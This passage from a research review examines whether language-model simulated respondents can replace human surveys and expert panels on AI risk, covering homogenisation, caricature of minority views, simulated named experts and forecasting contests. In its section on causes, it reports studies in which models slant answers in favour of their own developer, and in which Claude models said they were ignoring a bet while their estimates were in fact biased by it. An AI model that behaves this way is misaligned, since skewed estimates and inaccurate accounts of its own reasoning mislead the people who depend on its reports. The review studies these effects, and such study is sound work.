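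The smallest Llama model was less accurate and less homogenised than the others, which fits the argument. But all four models are old by late-2026 standards, and the test covered two heavily publicised questions. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* covered a wider set of topics. On questions that allowed several answers, it flagged options chosen by more than 5% of people but fewer than 1% of simulated respondents.

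### People who don't exist

A silicon sample can match the public's overall results on every question and still misrepresent which opinions individual people hold together. Suppose half of the public supports both a carbon tax and stricter AI laws, and the other half opposes both. A simulator that decides each answer by a separate coin toss will get about 50% support on each question, but about half of its simulated people will support one policy and oppose the other, which no one in the real population does.

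Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, devised a measure that detects this. They treat each person's answers to 100 questions as a point, and define the distance between two people as their average difference per question. They then calculate

coverage gap = distance from real people to the nearest simulated person / distance from real people to the nearest other real person

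Both distances are 95th percentiles, so they describe the real people whom the simulation represents worst. A gap of 1 means the simulated sample covers the public as well as a second human sample would. At 1.25, the distance to the nearest simulated person is a quarter larger than it would be to the nearest person in a second human sample.

They tested six language models on US respondents to the World Values Survey and the 2024 ANES. For comparison, they built samples using two statistical methods. The first draws each answer independently from the real distribution of answers to that question, like the coin tosses above. The second, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces the correlation between answers to each pair of questions.

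| Source of the simulated sample | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Second human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same, after matching each question's split to the real one | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

All six models did worse than independent draws, a method that ignores connections between opinions. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because both statistical methods used the real answers of the people in the test, which an organisation trying to avoid running a survey wouldn't have. The second human sample is a better standard, and every model fell short of that too.

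Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 and Llama 3.3 left out unusual people and produced respondents who clustered around the typical ones. On the ANES questions, the other three models also produced many respondents who resembled no real person.

Generating more respondents is an inefficient remedy. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, three of the models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey, while independent draws had almost closed theirs. Kumagae and Kaneko roughly extrapolate that these models would need 500,000 to 700,000 simulated people. Stronger models helped a little. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than independent draws on the ANES questions, but still worse than the copula.

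### Sensitivity to the prompt and the language model

The amount of detail in the personas can reverse the result of a simulated survey. When Li and colleagues described personas by sex, race and education, GPT-4's most common answer on abortion was that the law should always permit it. When they added religion, it became that the law should permit abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. About half of the real respondents chose the first answer and 23% the second, so the more detailed personas got the most common answer wrong.

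A real survey can't produce this contradiction, because the views of women are the combined views of religious and non-religious women, however finely the analyst divides them. A language model answers the prompts for "a woman" and "a Catholic woman with a degree" separately, so its answers for subgroups may not combine to match its answer for the whole group. Checking whether they do is easy and needs no human data. But a model can pass this test by giving the same answer for every group, which is roughly what happened with the question on immigration.

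Newer models and more information do not reliably make simulated respondents more accurate. In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, upgrading to GPT-5 and adding data on turnout and attitudes sometimes reduced accuracy, and one estimate on immigration was off by 11.3 percentage points. Chen and colleagues found that larger models exaggerated the link between demographic traits and opinions at least as much as the smallest model did. Ratto found that models could misrepresent the same group in different ways on the same question.

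Other settings matter less. Kumagae and Kaneko varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, from 0.1 to 1.5. The coverage gap moved by at most 0.033, so raising the temperature won't close it. Letting the model see all of a simulated respondent's previous answers, instead of up to three, was more useful and reduced the gap in all twelve tests.

The margin of error in a human poll reflects chance in who was sampled. Adding simulated respondents can shrink that margin to almost nothing, but the main uncertainty in a simulated poll comes from the choice of prompt and model. A researcher who tries several prompts or models and publishes only one result hides that uncertainty.

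### What richer information can do

The results improve when researchers give a model more than a person's demographic traits. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a telephone survey of 1,206 people conducted after Taiwan's January 2024 elections. They gave three open language models each person's five demographic traits and answers to 28 questions, then asked for the same person's answers to 14 others.

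The best language model, Qwen3.5, predicted 52% of answers correctly. Always choosing the most common answer gets 47%, and so does a regression on demographic traits alone. A random forest, a standard statistical method, reached 58% after learning from about 960 other respondents. The language models had no such examples, so coming within six points is respectable, and they could also predict answers to a question no survey has asked yet.

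Answers from two of the three language models also varied more than the random forest's, with 84–85% of the standard deviation of the real answers, compared with 72% for the random forest. The third model, Gemma 3, had 67%. Homogenisation is therefore partly a result of the task, as it was with the finance executives.

The 84–85% warrants caution because the prompt included the public's overall split on each question, which gave the models information about how much disagreement to expect. A simulated panel meant to replace a survey would not have that information. A model can also produce a realistic amount of spread while predicting individuals' answers incorrectly. On Taiwan's most sensitive question, a scale from independence to unification with China, gpt-oss's answers had 24% more spread than the real ones, but the model got only 28% of individuals exactly right. The random forest's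 answers had too little spread, but it got 56% right. On whether a strong leader should be able to ignore parliament, the language models' answers had less than half the real spread.

Long interviews provide still more information. Ku and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues, who built digital twins from two-hour interviews and reached 85% accuracy on the General Social Survey. That figure is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. If people give the same answer 80% of the time when asked again, a twin that matches 68% of their answers scores 85%. Kumagae and Kaneko note, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, that twins can predict individuals well and still misrepresent how attitudes correlate across the sample. But Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which digital twins did not yet replicate the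 views of the people they were modelled on.

Models can also be fine-tuned, or trained further, on real survey answers. Chen and colleagues cite work in which this brought models closer to the split of opinion in each country, though the models still generalised poorly. Kumagae and Kaneko did not test fine-tuned models, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning also produces realistic combinations of views.

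The most favourable evidence comes from tasks other than measuring opinion. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4's predictions for 70 social science experiments correlated at 0.91 with the real effects, although Toubia (2025) notes that language models tend to overestimate effect sizes. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study by Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs in which simulated shoppers rated personal-care products. Across 57 surveys, the simulated ratings reached about 90% of the reliability of a human survey. The questions were hypothetical, so the study doesn't show whether such ratings predict sales.

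### The 2026 midterm elections

Most of these tests use surveys whose results may have been in the training data. Verasight avoided this by simulating voters in 14 US Senate races five weeks before the November 2026 elections. It drew 1,000 personas per state from a detailed model of the population, adjusted to fit the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate.

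| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the two parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The simulated voters did worse on every row, but 14 races are too few to settle the question, particularly when most of the misses were in the same direction. The typical error here is a root-mean-square error, which splits into two parts:

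typical error² = average lean² + remaining error²

With the lean removed, the errors are 6.0 points for the simulated voters and 5.1 for the polls, so the simulation was only slightly worse at predicting how the states differed. Its extra lean may come partly from the personas rather than from GPT-6 Sol, because Verasight had fitted the personas to an election that Republicans won. The polls leaned the same way, so part of the error may also reflect late changes that neither method could have captured.

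The result is respectable for a method that interviewed nobody in those states, but it depended on human data for the 2024 vote and current party identification. The largest errors were among young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, the groups whose votes are hardest to predict from party. Verasight calls elections "arguably a best-case scenario" for the method, since voting depends so much on party.

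### From the public to experts

Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, separates prediction from measurement. A forecaster can predict an election without talking to voters, and Recht, though sceptical of silicon samples, considers language models excellent at prediction. The academic disputes are about whether the models' answers can measure what the public thinks. Opinion surveys mostly concern measurement, so they are better evidence about whether a simulated panel can report experts' beliefs than about whether its estimate of a ransomware attack's success rate is right.

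Results from simulating public surveys probably overstate how well simulated experts would reproduce a profession's views. Pollsters have asked many of the same questions for decades and mostly offer a few fixed options, and party affiliation predicts a large share of the answers. Questions about AI risk have few of these advantages.

Experts might be easier to simulate in one respect, because their opinions about AI may be related to one another. For example, their expectations about the speed of progress may help to predict their views on regulation or extinction. Ku and colleagues found that opinions were most predictable where they were linked by party, with 67% of answers predicted correctly on which party would best improve welfare. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues could be used to test whether experts' opinions are also predictable from one another. Many of its experts rated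 several of the 24 risks, so a researcher could give a language model some of an expert's ratings and have it predict the rest.

Such a test should include simple alternatives, as Chen and colleagues' did. If a simulated panel can't beat the average of the last human survey, or a regression on experts' earlier answers, its low cost is no advantage. The test should also measure whether the panel reproduces the combinations of views that experts hold. Some experts may expect very capable AI within a few years and still consider catastrophe unlikely, while others expect slow progress and are alarmed. A simulated panel could match experts' median answers to both questions without containing anyone from either group. A government using that panel to decide whether faster progress calls for stricter rules would see a link between speed and danger that many experts reject.

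## How strong safety concerns and other minority views are represented

A simulated panel can misrepresent people with unusual opinions in three ways. It can omit their view, caricature it by pairing a realistic estimate with reasons that nobody who holds the view would give, or attribute a view to a named person who doesn't hold it. All three can happen to researchers who think AI will probably cause a catastrophe as well as to those who put the chance close to zero.

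### What a matching average can hide

Suppose 20 experts estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Fourteen say 2%, four say 10% and two say 70%, so their mean is 10.4%. If all 20 members of a simulated panel say 10%, the panel's mean is only 0.4 points lower, but the panel leaves out both the 2% and the 70% positions, which are the two sides of the dispute.

Losing the highest and lowest estimates could change a decision. If a government would pay for an expensive safeguard only when the risk is above 5%, fourteen of the real estimates are too low to justify it, while all 20 simulated ones are high enough. If the threshold is 20%, two of the real estimates are high enough and none of the simulated ones are. Something similar probably happened with cyberattacks, where SaferAI's simulated experts gave lower totals than the human experts, partly because they disagreed less with one another.

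Comparing means is an especially poor way to notice missing sceptics. If two of the fourteen experts had given estimates 200 times lower, 0.01% instead of 2%, the mean would have fallen only from 10.4% to 10.2%. By contrast, leaving out the two experts at 70% would cut the mean to 3.8%. An organiser should therefore also count the answers above a high threshold and below a low one.

Another option is to count positions. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, borrow a measure of diversity from ecology:

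effective number of positions = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

Here *p* is the share of the panel holding each position. The human panel in the example has 2.2 effective positions and the simulated panel has one. The measure ignores how far apart the positions are, so it would give the same result if the two most worried experts had said 11% instead of 70%.

None of these checks can detect a caricature or a false attribution. If a panel swaps the estimates of two named experts, the mean, the spread and the number of positions all stay the same.

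### Groups as outsiders imagine them

The main experiment on how personas represent groups concerns demographic identities. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson recruited 3,200 people in the United States for *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). They covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, including combinations such as Black women. For each identity, they collected answers from members of the group and from outsiders imitating them. Four language models, including GPT-4, also answered as each identity, 100 times per question.

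The questions were open-ended. Some were about life as a member of the group, some were about politics, and others were narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive. Wang and colleagues then measured whether the models' answers were closer to the members' own answers or to the outsiders' imitations.

On the question about life in the group, the researchers made 24 comparisons for each identity, using six measures for each of the four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about not being able to fully see the crowds at the border. The effect did not appear in the narrower tasks.

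Wang and colleagues trace the problem to training text, which rarely identifies its author's background. A sentence containing "a blind person" may well come from someone who can see. A language model therefore learns more about what others write about blind people than about what blind people write themselves.

The models' answers also varied less than those of real group members on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five options, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three across 100 answers.

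The remedies helped only partly. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to those of Black participants, but this helped less in matching White participants. Raising the temperature made GPT-4 incoherent before its answers varied as much in meaning as people's. When the aim was only to collect a wide range of ideas, random personal details usually worked better than demographic traits.

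These figures come from 2023 models and don't describe current ones, although Pew's 2026 study still found especially large errors for some groups. The explanation may also apply to AI risk. People who write about "doomers" or "AI risk denialists" are usually describing someone they disagree with. For example, Roman Yampolskiy, who considers catastrophe almost certain, wrote a 2021 paper called *AI Risk Denialism* (cited in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). A persona with either label could therefore reflect how opponents describe the view. The problem may be smaller than for people with impaired vision, because researchers on both sides publish a lot about their own views.

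### Measuring caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposed a way to measure caricature in open-ended answers. Its definition requires a caricature to be recognisable as the persona and to exaggerate the persona's traits at the expense of the topic.

To test the first condition, they trained a classifier to tell the persona's answers from those of an unspecified "person". For the second, they found the words that distinguish a neutral person discussing the topic from the persona speaking with no topic at all. These words define a scale from topic to persona. If *s* is the average position of a set of answers on that scale, then

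exaggeration = (*s*(persona on topic) − *s*(neutral person on topic)) / (*s*(persona, no topic) − *s*(neutral person on topic))

A score of 0 means the persona discusses the topic much as anyone would, and a score of 1 means its identity dominates the answer as much as if no topic had been given.

Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 15 personas. In simulated forum posts, it exaggerated non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas the most. For example, when simulating a non-binary person commenting on computers and electronics, it wrote mostly about identity. GPT-4 produced the most caricature on broad, uncontroversial topics such as health, and less on more specific topics.

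A low score does not rule out stereotypes. Simulated women scored low, but one praised a new vacuum cleaner for making her cleaning routine easier.

An organiser could apply the same measure to a panel about AI risk by asking a simulated safety researcher about AI in schools or data-centre electricity use and checking whether the answer turns to extinction. The result on specific topics is mildly encouraging, because a good elicitation question is much more specific than "health".

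Caricature can also affect numbers. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5 exaggerated the hostility between US parties and between racial groups about sevenfold. It also cites work in which models gave more socially acceptable answers than people on sensitive topics. A simulated panel could therefore exaggerate the hostility between two camps and make each camp's views seem milder than they are.

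### Personas told to be worried or sceptical about AI

Little research has tested personas with stated views on AI risk. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) includes one pair, but uses it to study a technique for changing a model's behaviour rather than to simulate experts. The instructions describe a sceptic who sees AI systems as "inherently safe and beneficial" and does not prioritise concerns about their dangers, and a worried persona who prioritises those dangers and the need for oversight.

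Many real sceptics would not recognise themselves in the "inherently safe" persona. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites an article titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Someone who agrees with that headline may put the chance of extinction near zero and still want strict rules on AI. Others may give a low estimate because they doubt current methods will lead to human-level AI. A panel that used this persona could therefore include a near-zero estimate and still misrepresent what sceptics want governments to do.

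The worried persona is just as vague. It could describe a researcher who puts the risk at 10% or one who puts it at 70%, and it doesn't include the reasons their estimates differ.

A better persona would cover several beliefs. *Why They Disagree* (2025) classifies opinions as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral on separate topics, such as programming productivity and AI rights. Similarly, a persona for an AI risk panel could specify how fast the person expects AI to progress, which harms they consider likely and how much they trust existing safeguards.

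A persona that starts from the right beliefs may still respond wrongly to new arguments. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a study in which real adults became less confident in religious beliefs when a trusted expert called the mechanism behind them "a mystery". Language models given these adults' profiles matched their starting confidence, but after the expert's remark, the models' confidence in the religious beliefs held steady, while their confidence in scientific ones fell more than people's did. This is a problem for a simulated Delphi study, where the second round depends on how dissenters react to other people's reasons.

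Disagreement about AI policy can also disappear almost immediately in simulated discussions. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 discussions in which AI agents representing simulated members of the US public had to agree on rules for large groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed.

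The agents disagreed more when the researchers made them divide a fixed budget among four priorities. Some of the early agreement may therefore have come from the task, since people with different priorities can all accept a vaguely worded policy. A question that forces a choice is a better test of whether minority views survive.

### Do language models favour AI?

If language models favour AI, a simulated panel could under-represent people who dislike or distrust it. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that all 11 models they tested favoured AI. The models estimated salaries for real US jobs from details such as title, occupation and location. In 495 matched pairs, the AI job actually paid 2.7% more than the other job on average. Changing only the title to that of the AI job raised the models' estimates by 10.2%.

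The models also overestimated how many degrees and other credentials AI programmes awarded, by about 28% relative to similar computing programmes. When asked for general advice on investments, careers, study or start-ups, they included AI in 75% of their top-five lists and usually ranked it first. No correct figure exists for how often AI belongs on such a list, so the salary and degree results are stronger evidence of bias. Because all 11 models erred in the same direction on both, combining models from several developers would not remove the bias.

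These experiments measured how highly the models rate AI as a field, not how much risk they assign to it. Trabelsi and colleagues cite a study by Bojic and colleagues (2025) in which language models gave more positive responses than people did about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks. But a positive response doesn't imply a low risk estimate. The typical model in Kauk's survey gave extinction a 10% probability, twice the researchers' median.

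Both results would make sense if language models tend to treat AI as very important. A simulated panel would then be most likely to leave out the view that AI is overrated, and is neither a great opportunity nor a great danger. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Possible causes

One possible cause is how often a view appears in training text. Rios-Sialer (2026) argues in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that training data leaves out some groups' views and that models then concentrate further on the most common patterns. Wright and colleagues found some evidence that the amount of text matters. On country-specific topics, models' claims matched English-language Wikipedia better than local-language Wikipedia.

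How often a view appears in text doesn't show how many people hold it, because the written record over-represents people who publish their opinions. Frequency in text also doesn't easily explain why models so rarely give very high estimates of AI risk, since many such estimates from well-known people are easy to find online.

The trend over time is partly encouraging. Wright and colleagues compared 27 systems on 155 topics and found that the range of claims in their answers had grown considerably over three years. Every system still produced a narrower range than the top 40 Google results, and larger models produced a narrower range than smaller ones. Kauk found that newer models agree more closely with one another, which doesn't contradict the growth in range because each model's answers can become more varied while different models converge.

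Wright and colleagues also found that giving models retrieved web pages increased the range of claims they made. An organiser could therefore include papers by both very worried and unworried researchers on AI risk in the panel's briefing.

Post-training could also push models towards moderate answers. Rios-Sialer cites studies in which models produced a narrower range of ideas after post-training than before it. But Wang and colleagues found that even a model whose developers had removed moralising answers from its training data understated the variety within groups, so training for caution can't be the whole explanation. In July 2026, Ku and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had systematically compared models with and without their safety training on the same survey. Running that comparison on a question about AI risk would provide much better evidence of the effect of safety training.

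A developer's commercial interest might influence its model's answers too. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were gentler on stories about their own company, while those from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no such tendency. The effect was about four times as large for xAI as for OpenAI. The experiment could not show whether the companies intended this favoritism, whether it was a side effect of training, or whether the models developed it as a goal themselves.

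Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found a similar effect on forecasts. They asked models for the probability that the AI bubble would burst within five years, and mentioned that the user was considering investing in a particular AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when that company was Anthropic, their developer. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a slight bias against Google.

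This doesn't establish whether commercial interest would raise or lower an estimate of extinction risk. A company might benefit if its models understate the danger, but some developers also warn about it publicly. A simple precaution is to leave company names out of the briefing, or to vary them and see whether the estimates change.

Telling a simulated panel how its answers will be used could bias those answers. In a second experiment, Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate obscure quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them about a bet that would send money to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold. The researchers calculated that this biased roughly 80% of the answers from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 16% from GPT-5.6. The Claude models often wrote that they were ignoring the bet. If a briefing mentions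 that a high estimate will lead to new safeguards, a model's moral preferences might affect the estimate in the same way.

The best-supported cause is that designers describe personas by job or background instead of by belief. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a study that scored digital twins relative to people's own consistency. Twins based on demographic traits scored 0.74 and those based on interviews scored 0.83, closing about a third of the gap to a perfect score of 1. This cause is also the easiest to address, because an organiser can interview experts about their beliefs without retraining a model.

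### Simulating named people

An organiser could try to ensure that all the main camps are present by simulating well-known researchers by name. No published study appears to have tested how accurately language models simulate individual AI researchers, though Cheng and colleagues list earlier work that simulated US Supreme Court justices.

The closest evidence comes from the digital twins of finance executives, which worked well only when the model had the executive's past answers. Graham and colleagues also caution that matching an executive's answer doesn't show that the model reasoned as the executive did. A simulated researcher's written reasons are therefore even less certain than the number given with them.

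A simulation of a famous expert can look more accurate than it is. A language model prompted to answer as Geoffrey Hinton may repeat his published estimate of AI risk, but its answers on topics he has never discussed are guesses, and readers can't easily tell the two apart. The guesses may just extrapolate from the expert's reputation. For example, a model might give a researcher known for dismissing extinction risk a low estimate for AI-assisted fraud, even if fraud is the risk that worries them most.

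A simulated panel run on one company's model might also portray that company's leader more favourably than a rival's. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) found that models associated positive words with their own company and chief executive more than with competitors'. The preference followed the identity given in the prompt, so GPT-4o favoured Gemini when the researchers told it that it was Gemini.

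Even an accurate simulation raises the question of consent, because someone who answers a survey or publishes an essay has not agreed to have new opinions generated in their name. Some survey data already comes with similar limits. Kumagae and Kaneko, for example, note that they follow their datasets' terms of use and do not investigate specific respondents. If LEAP used simulated twins to fill in for members who miss a survey, it should ask those members first.

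People may accept being represented if they take part in the process. Anthis and colleagues had 746 people try three ways of setting a budget for AI safety. In one, they joined the discussion themselves. In another, an AI agent interviewed them and then spoke for them. In the third, they gave their views to a single AI system that decided alone. Most preferred to speak for themselves, but the agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

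These participants knew about their agents and had told the agents what they wanted, so the result doesn't show that people would accept a simulation built from their public writing without their permission. Wang and colleagues point to a long history of others speaking for disabled people. For instance, caretakers of autistic people have promoted medical treatment while autistic people's own wishes for accommodation and less stigma went unheard. AI researchers generally have more power to object, but a government could still read a generated opinion before the researcher being simulated learns of it.

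An organiser who wants to use real names should get each person's permission, let them correct or withdraw the answers before publication, and label the answers as generated. Without permission, the panel can still include the person's published arguments, with a date and source, but no new estimate in their name.

### Human panels lose views too

Defenders of simulated panels can reply that human panels also under-represent some views, because organisers choose whom to invite and many invitees decline. The low response to Grace and colleagues' survey and Thomas Dietterich's refusal to take part suggest that they are right.

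The choice of experts can also change the result a lot. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 33% of people working on AI and language technology had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56% of the experts in a 2025 Pew survey. The public was also less favourable in the newer study (10% compared with 17%), so some of the difference may come from wording or timing. But the gap between the expert groups is 23 percentage points, compared with 7 for the public, and how the experts were selected could explain much of it.

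Still, selection usually shrinks a minority without removing it. Suppose one researcher in ten puts the risk at 70%, and these researchers are half as likely as others to respond. They will make up about 5% of respondents. A panel of 20 will include none of them about a third of the time, while a panel of 200 will almost certainly include some. The same arithmetic applies to researchers who put the risk near zero. But if every simulated expert answers 10%, a larger simulated panel will still include neither view.

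In the 2023 survey, roughly one in twenty respondents answered 70% or more. If people with such views were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be about one in 39. Selection could therefore have doubled this group's apparent size, but it can't explain why language models so rarely gave high estimates.

Organisers of a human panel can also investigate who is missing by comparing respondents with the people they invited and asking some of those who declined why they did so. A simulated panel has no list of people who declined, and if its personas come from an earlier survey, it inherits that survey's gaps. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* cites a similar argument by Crockett and Messeri (2025), who warn that simulated participants can reinforce existing sampling biases while making the results seem more general.

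A simulated panel could draw on the published arguments of people who refuse to take part in surveys. An organiser could use those arguments to find objections that the human panel never raised, and then put the objections to that panel. This would not show how many researchers share them.

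## Forecasts that can be scored

A simulated panel could represent expert opinion badly and still forecast well. Its median only has to be close to the actual outcome, whether or not the panellists disagree as real experts would. Economics is a good field for checking this, because central banks have asked professional forecasters the same questions for decades and the true figures are known within a few years.

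### Two simulations of economic forecasters

Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, simulated the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects predictions from 50 to 60 experts each quarter. They searched a public collection of about 370 million short descriptions of people and kept 2,368 that dealt with European monetary policy. GPT-4o answered 50 rounds of the survey, from early 2013 to mid-2025, as each persona. Every prompt also contained recent economic data, the bank's latest policy statement and the human panel's median forecasts from the previous round.

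The table gives the average error of each panel's median forecast in the rounds up to 2023, and the typical standard deviation within each panel over all 50 rounds. All figures are in percentage points, and "long term" means four to five years ahead.

| | Error, GPT-4o | Error, humans | Spread, GPT-4o | Spread, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current year | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.030 | 0.164 |
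| Inflation, long term | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.009 | 0.210 |
| GDP growth, current year | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.183 |
| GDP growth, year after next | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.042 | 0.262 |
| Unemployment, current year | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.047 | 0.194 |
| Unemployment, long term | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.024 | 0.582 |

GPT-4o was about as accurate as the experts, but its 2,368 personas gave almost identical forecasts. The experts disagreed more about distant years than about the current one, as one would expect, while the personas agreed most closely about the most distant year. The personas' median forecast for long-term unemployment was off by a full point on average, about forty times their spread, so an analyst who used the spread to judge uncertainty would have thought the forecast nearly exact. The experts' error was less than twice their spread.

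The personas didn't make the forecasts more accurate either. Iadisernia and Camassa also ran each round 100 times with no persona, and the errors differed by only 0.01 points on average, a gap that chance could easily produce. But they had removed every persona with an opinion, such as an economist who was optimistic about growth or a critic of central banks, so the remaining personas differed in specialism but hardly at all in outlook. The experiment is good evidence that job descriptions don't improve accuracy, but it didn't test personas with real differences of belief.

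Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, did find that personas helped. They simulated the equivalent American survey from 1999 to 2023, mainly with the smaller model GPT-4o mini, and based each persona on a real participant's name, education, employer and location. The simulated forecasts were often more accurate than the human ones, especially for later quarters. Removing the personal details raised errors slightly, removing the current economic data raised them significantly, and removing the previous round's human medians raised them drastically.

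They explain the last result with a simple model of forecasting:

outcome = *f*(*x*, *z*) + chance

Here *x* is information that anyone can put in a table, such as last month's inflation, and *z* is what experts know but can't easily write down, such as a private insight or a feel for the subject. A language model receives only *x*. The previous human median reflects some of *z*, so including it gives the model part of the experts' judgment.

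The two studies therefore disagree little about personas, since one found no benefit and the other a slight one. Both simulations also started from a recent human answer. Repeating last quarter's median might have done well too, particularly for long-term inflation, where forecasts barely move. Iadisernia and Camassa leave removing the medians to future work.

The studies differ more on the spread of forecasts. Hansen and colleagues report that their simulated panel reproduced the human panel's disagreement. The difference may arise because personas based on real forecasters vary in more relevant ways than filtered descriptions do. The choice of language model probably doesn't explain it, since GPT-4o mini behaved much like GPT-4o in Iadisernia and Camassa's preliminary runs.

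For AI risk, the dependence on human medians matters more than the personas. A monthly survey such as LEAP could supply a recent human answer, and a simulation might then keep the figures current between waves. But the economic results give little reason to expect the same accuracy on a question that no human panel has answered.

### When past questions leak their answers

Backtesting, or testing a forecaster on past events, is quick because the outcomes are already known. But a language model's training data may include those outcomes. GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, so it probably included the outcomes of most of the 50 European rounds.

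Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't stop answers from leaking into its forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, cites *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, which measured a 52% gap in forecast error when language models had to pretend not to know something. Search tools can also leak answers. A search engine may misdate a page, so a model limited to articles from before an event may read one written after it.

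Both groups of economists took precautions against memorisation. Hansen and colleagues gave the model only the data available at each date, and separately prompted it to recall the true figures. Its errors were 16 times as large on the recall test as when forecasting the current quarter, so it had not memorised the tables. But a model that can't recall the unemployment rate for late 2008 has still been trained on text about the financial crisis, and that may be enough to improve a forecast dated a few months earlier.

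It is safer to test the model on events after its training data ends. GPT-4o stayed broadly competitive with the human panel on the six European survey rounds from 2024 and 2025, though that is too few rounds to rank the two. Its average error for current-year inflation was 0.10 points, compared with 0.01 for the humans, and its average error for unemployment was 0.05, compared with 0.15.

Some early reports that language models had matched top forecasters relied on backtests, which score forecasts on past questions. In one backtest that Metaculus reviewed, a system had an error score of 0.0934 on 177 questions, slightly lower than the human crowd's 0.0952. The result was not replicated on a different set of questions, and the system's advantage depended on a statistical correction that its developers applied to its forecasts but not to the crowd's.

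### Live contests with human forecasters

Two continuing contests avoid the problem by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. It uses the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and lower is better.

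In October 2025 the best language model on ForecastBench scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leader was a system from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear 41% of the time. It also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets. Those questions need judgment about one-off events more often than the benchmark's other questions, which are generated from data series such as share prices.

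In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. The superforecasters gave their answers in 2024, mostly working alone, and have not answered the questions given to today's systems. The institute adjusts scores for the difficulty of each question but accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also points out that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an earlier model, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. A system can score well by staying close to those prices, with almost no independent forecasting.

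FutureEval, the contest that Metaculus runs, answers the complaint about old human forecasts. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the AI systems ("bots") each season, and Metaculus hides their answers so that the bots can't copy them. It then compares the professionals' combined forecast with that of a team of the ten best bots. For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

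100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

A score of 0 is a tie. A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, in relative terms.

The bot team's average score against the professionals was between −8.9 and −20.0 in the four seasons from mid-2024 to mid-2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports scores of −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap was far from statistically significant, and the reported significance level implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either side could have a modest lead. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every bot.

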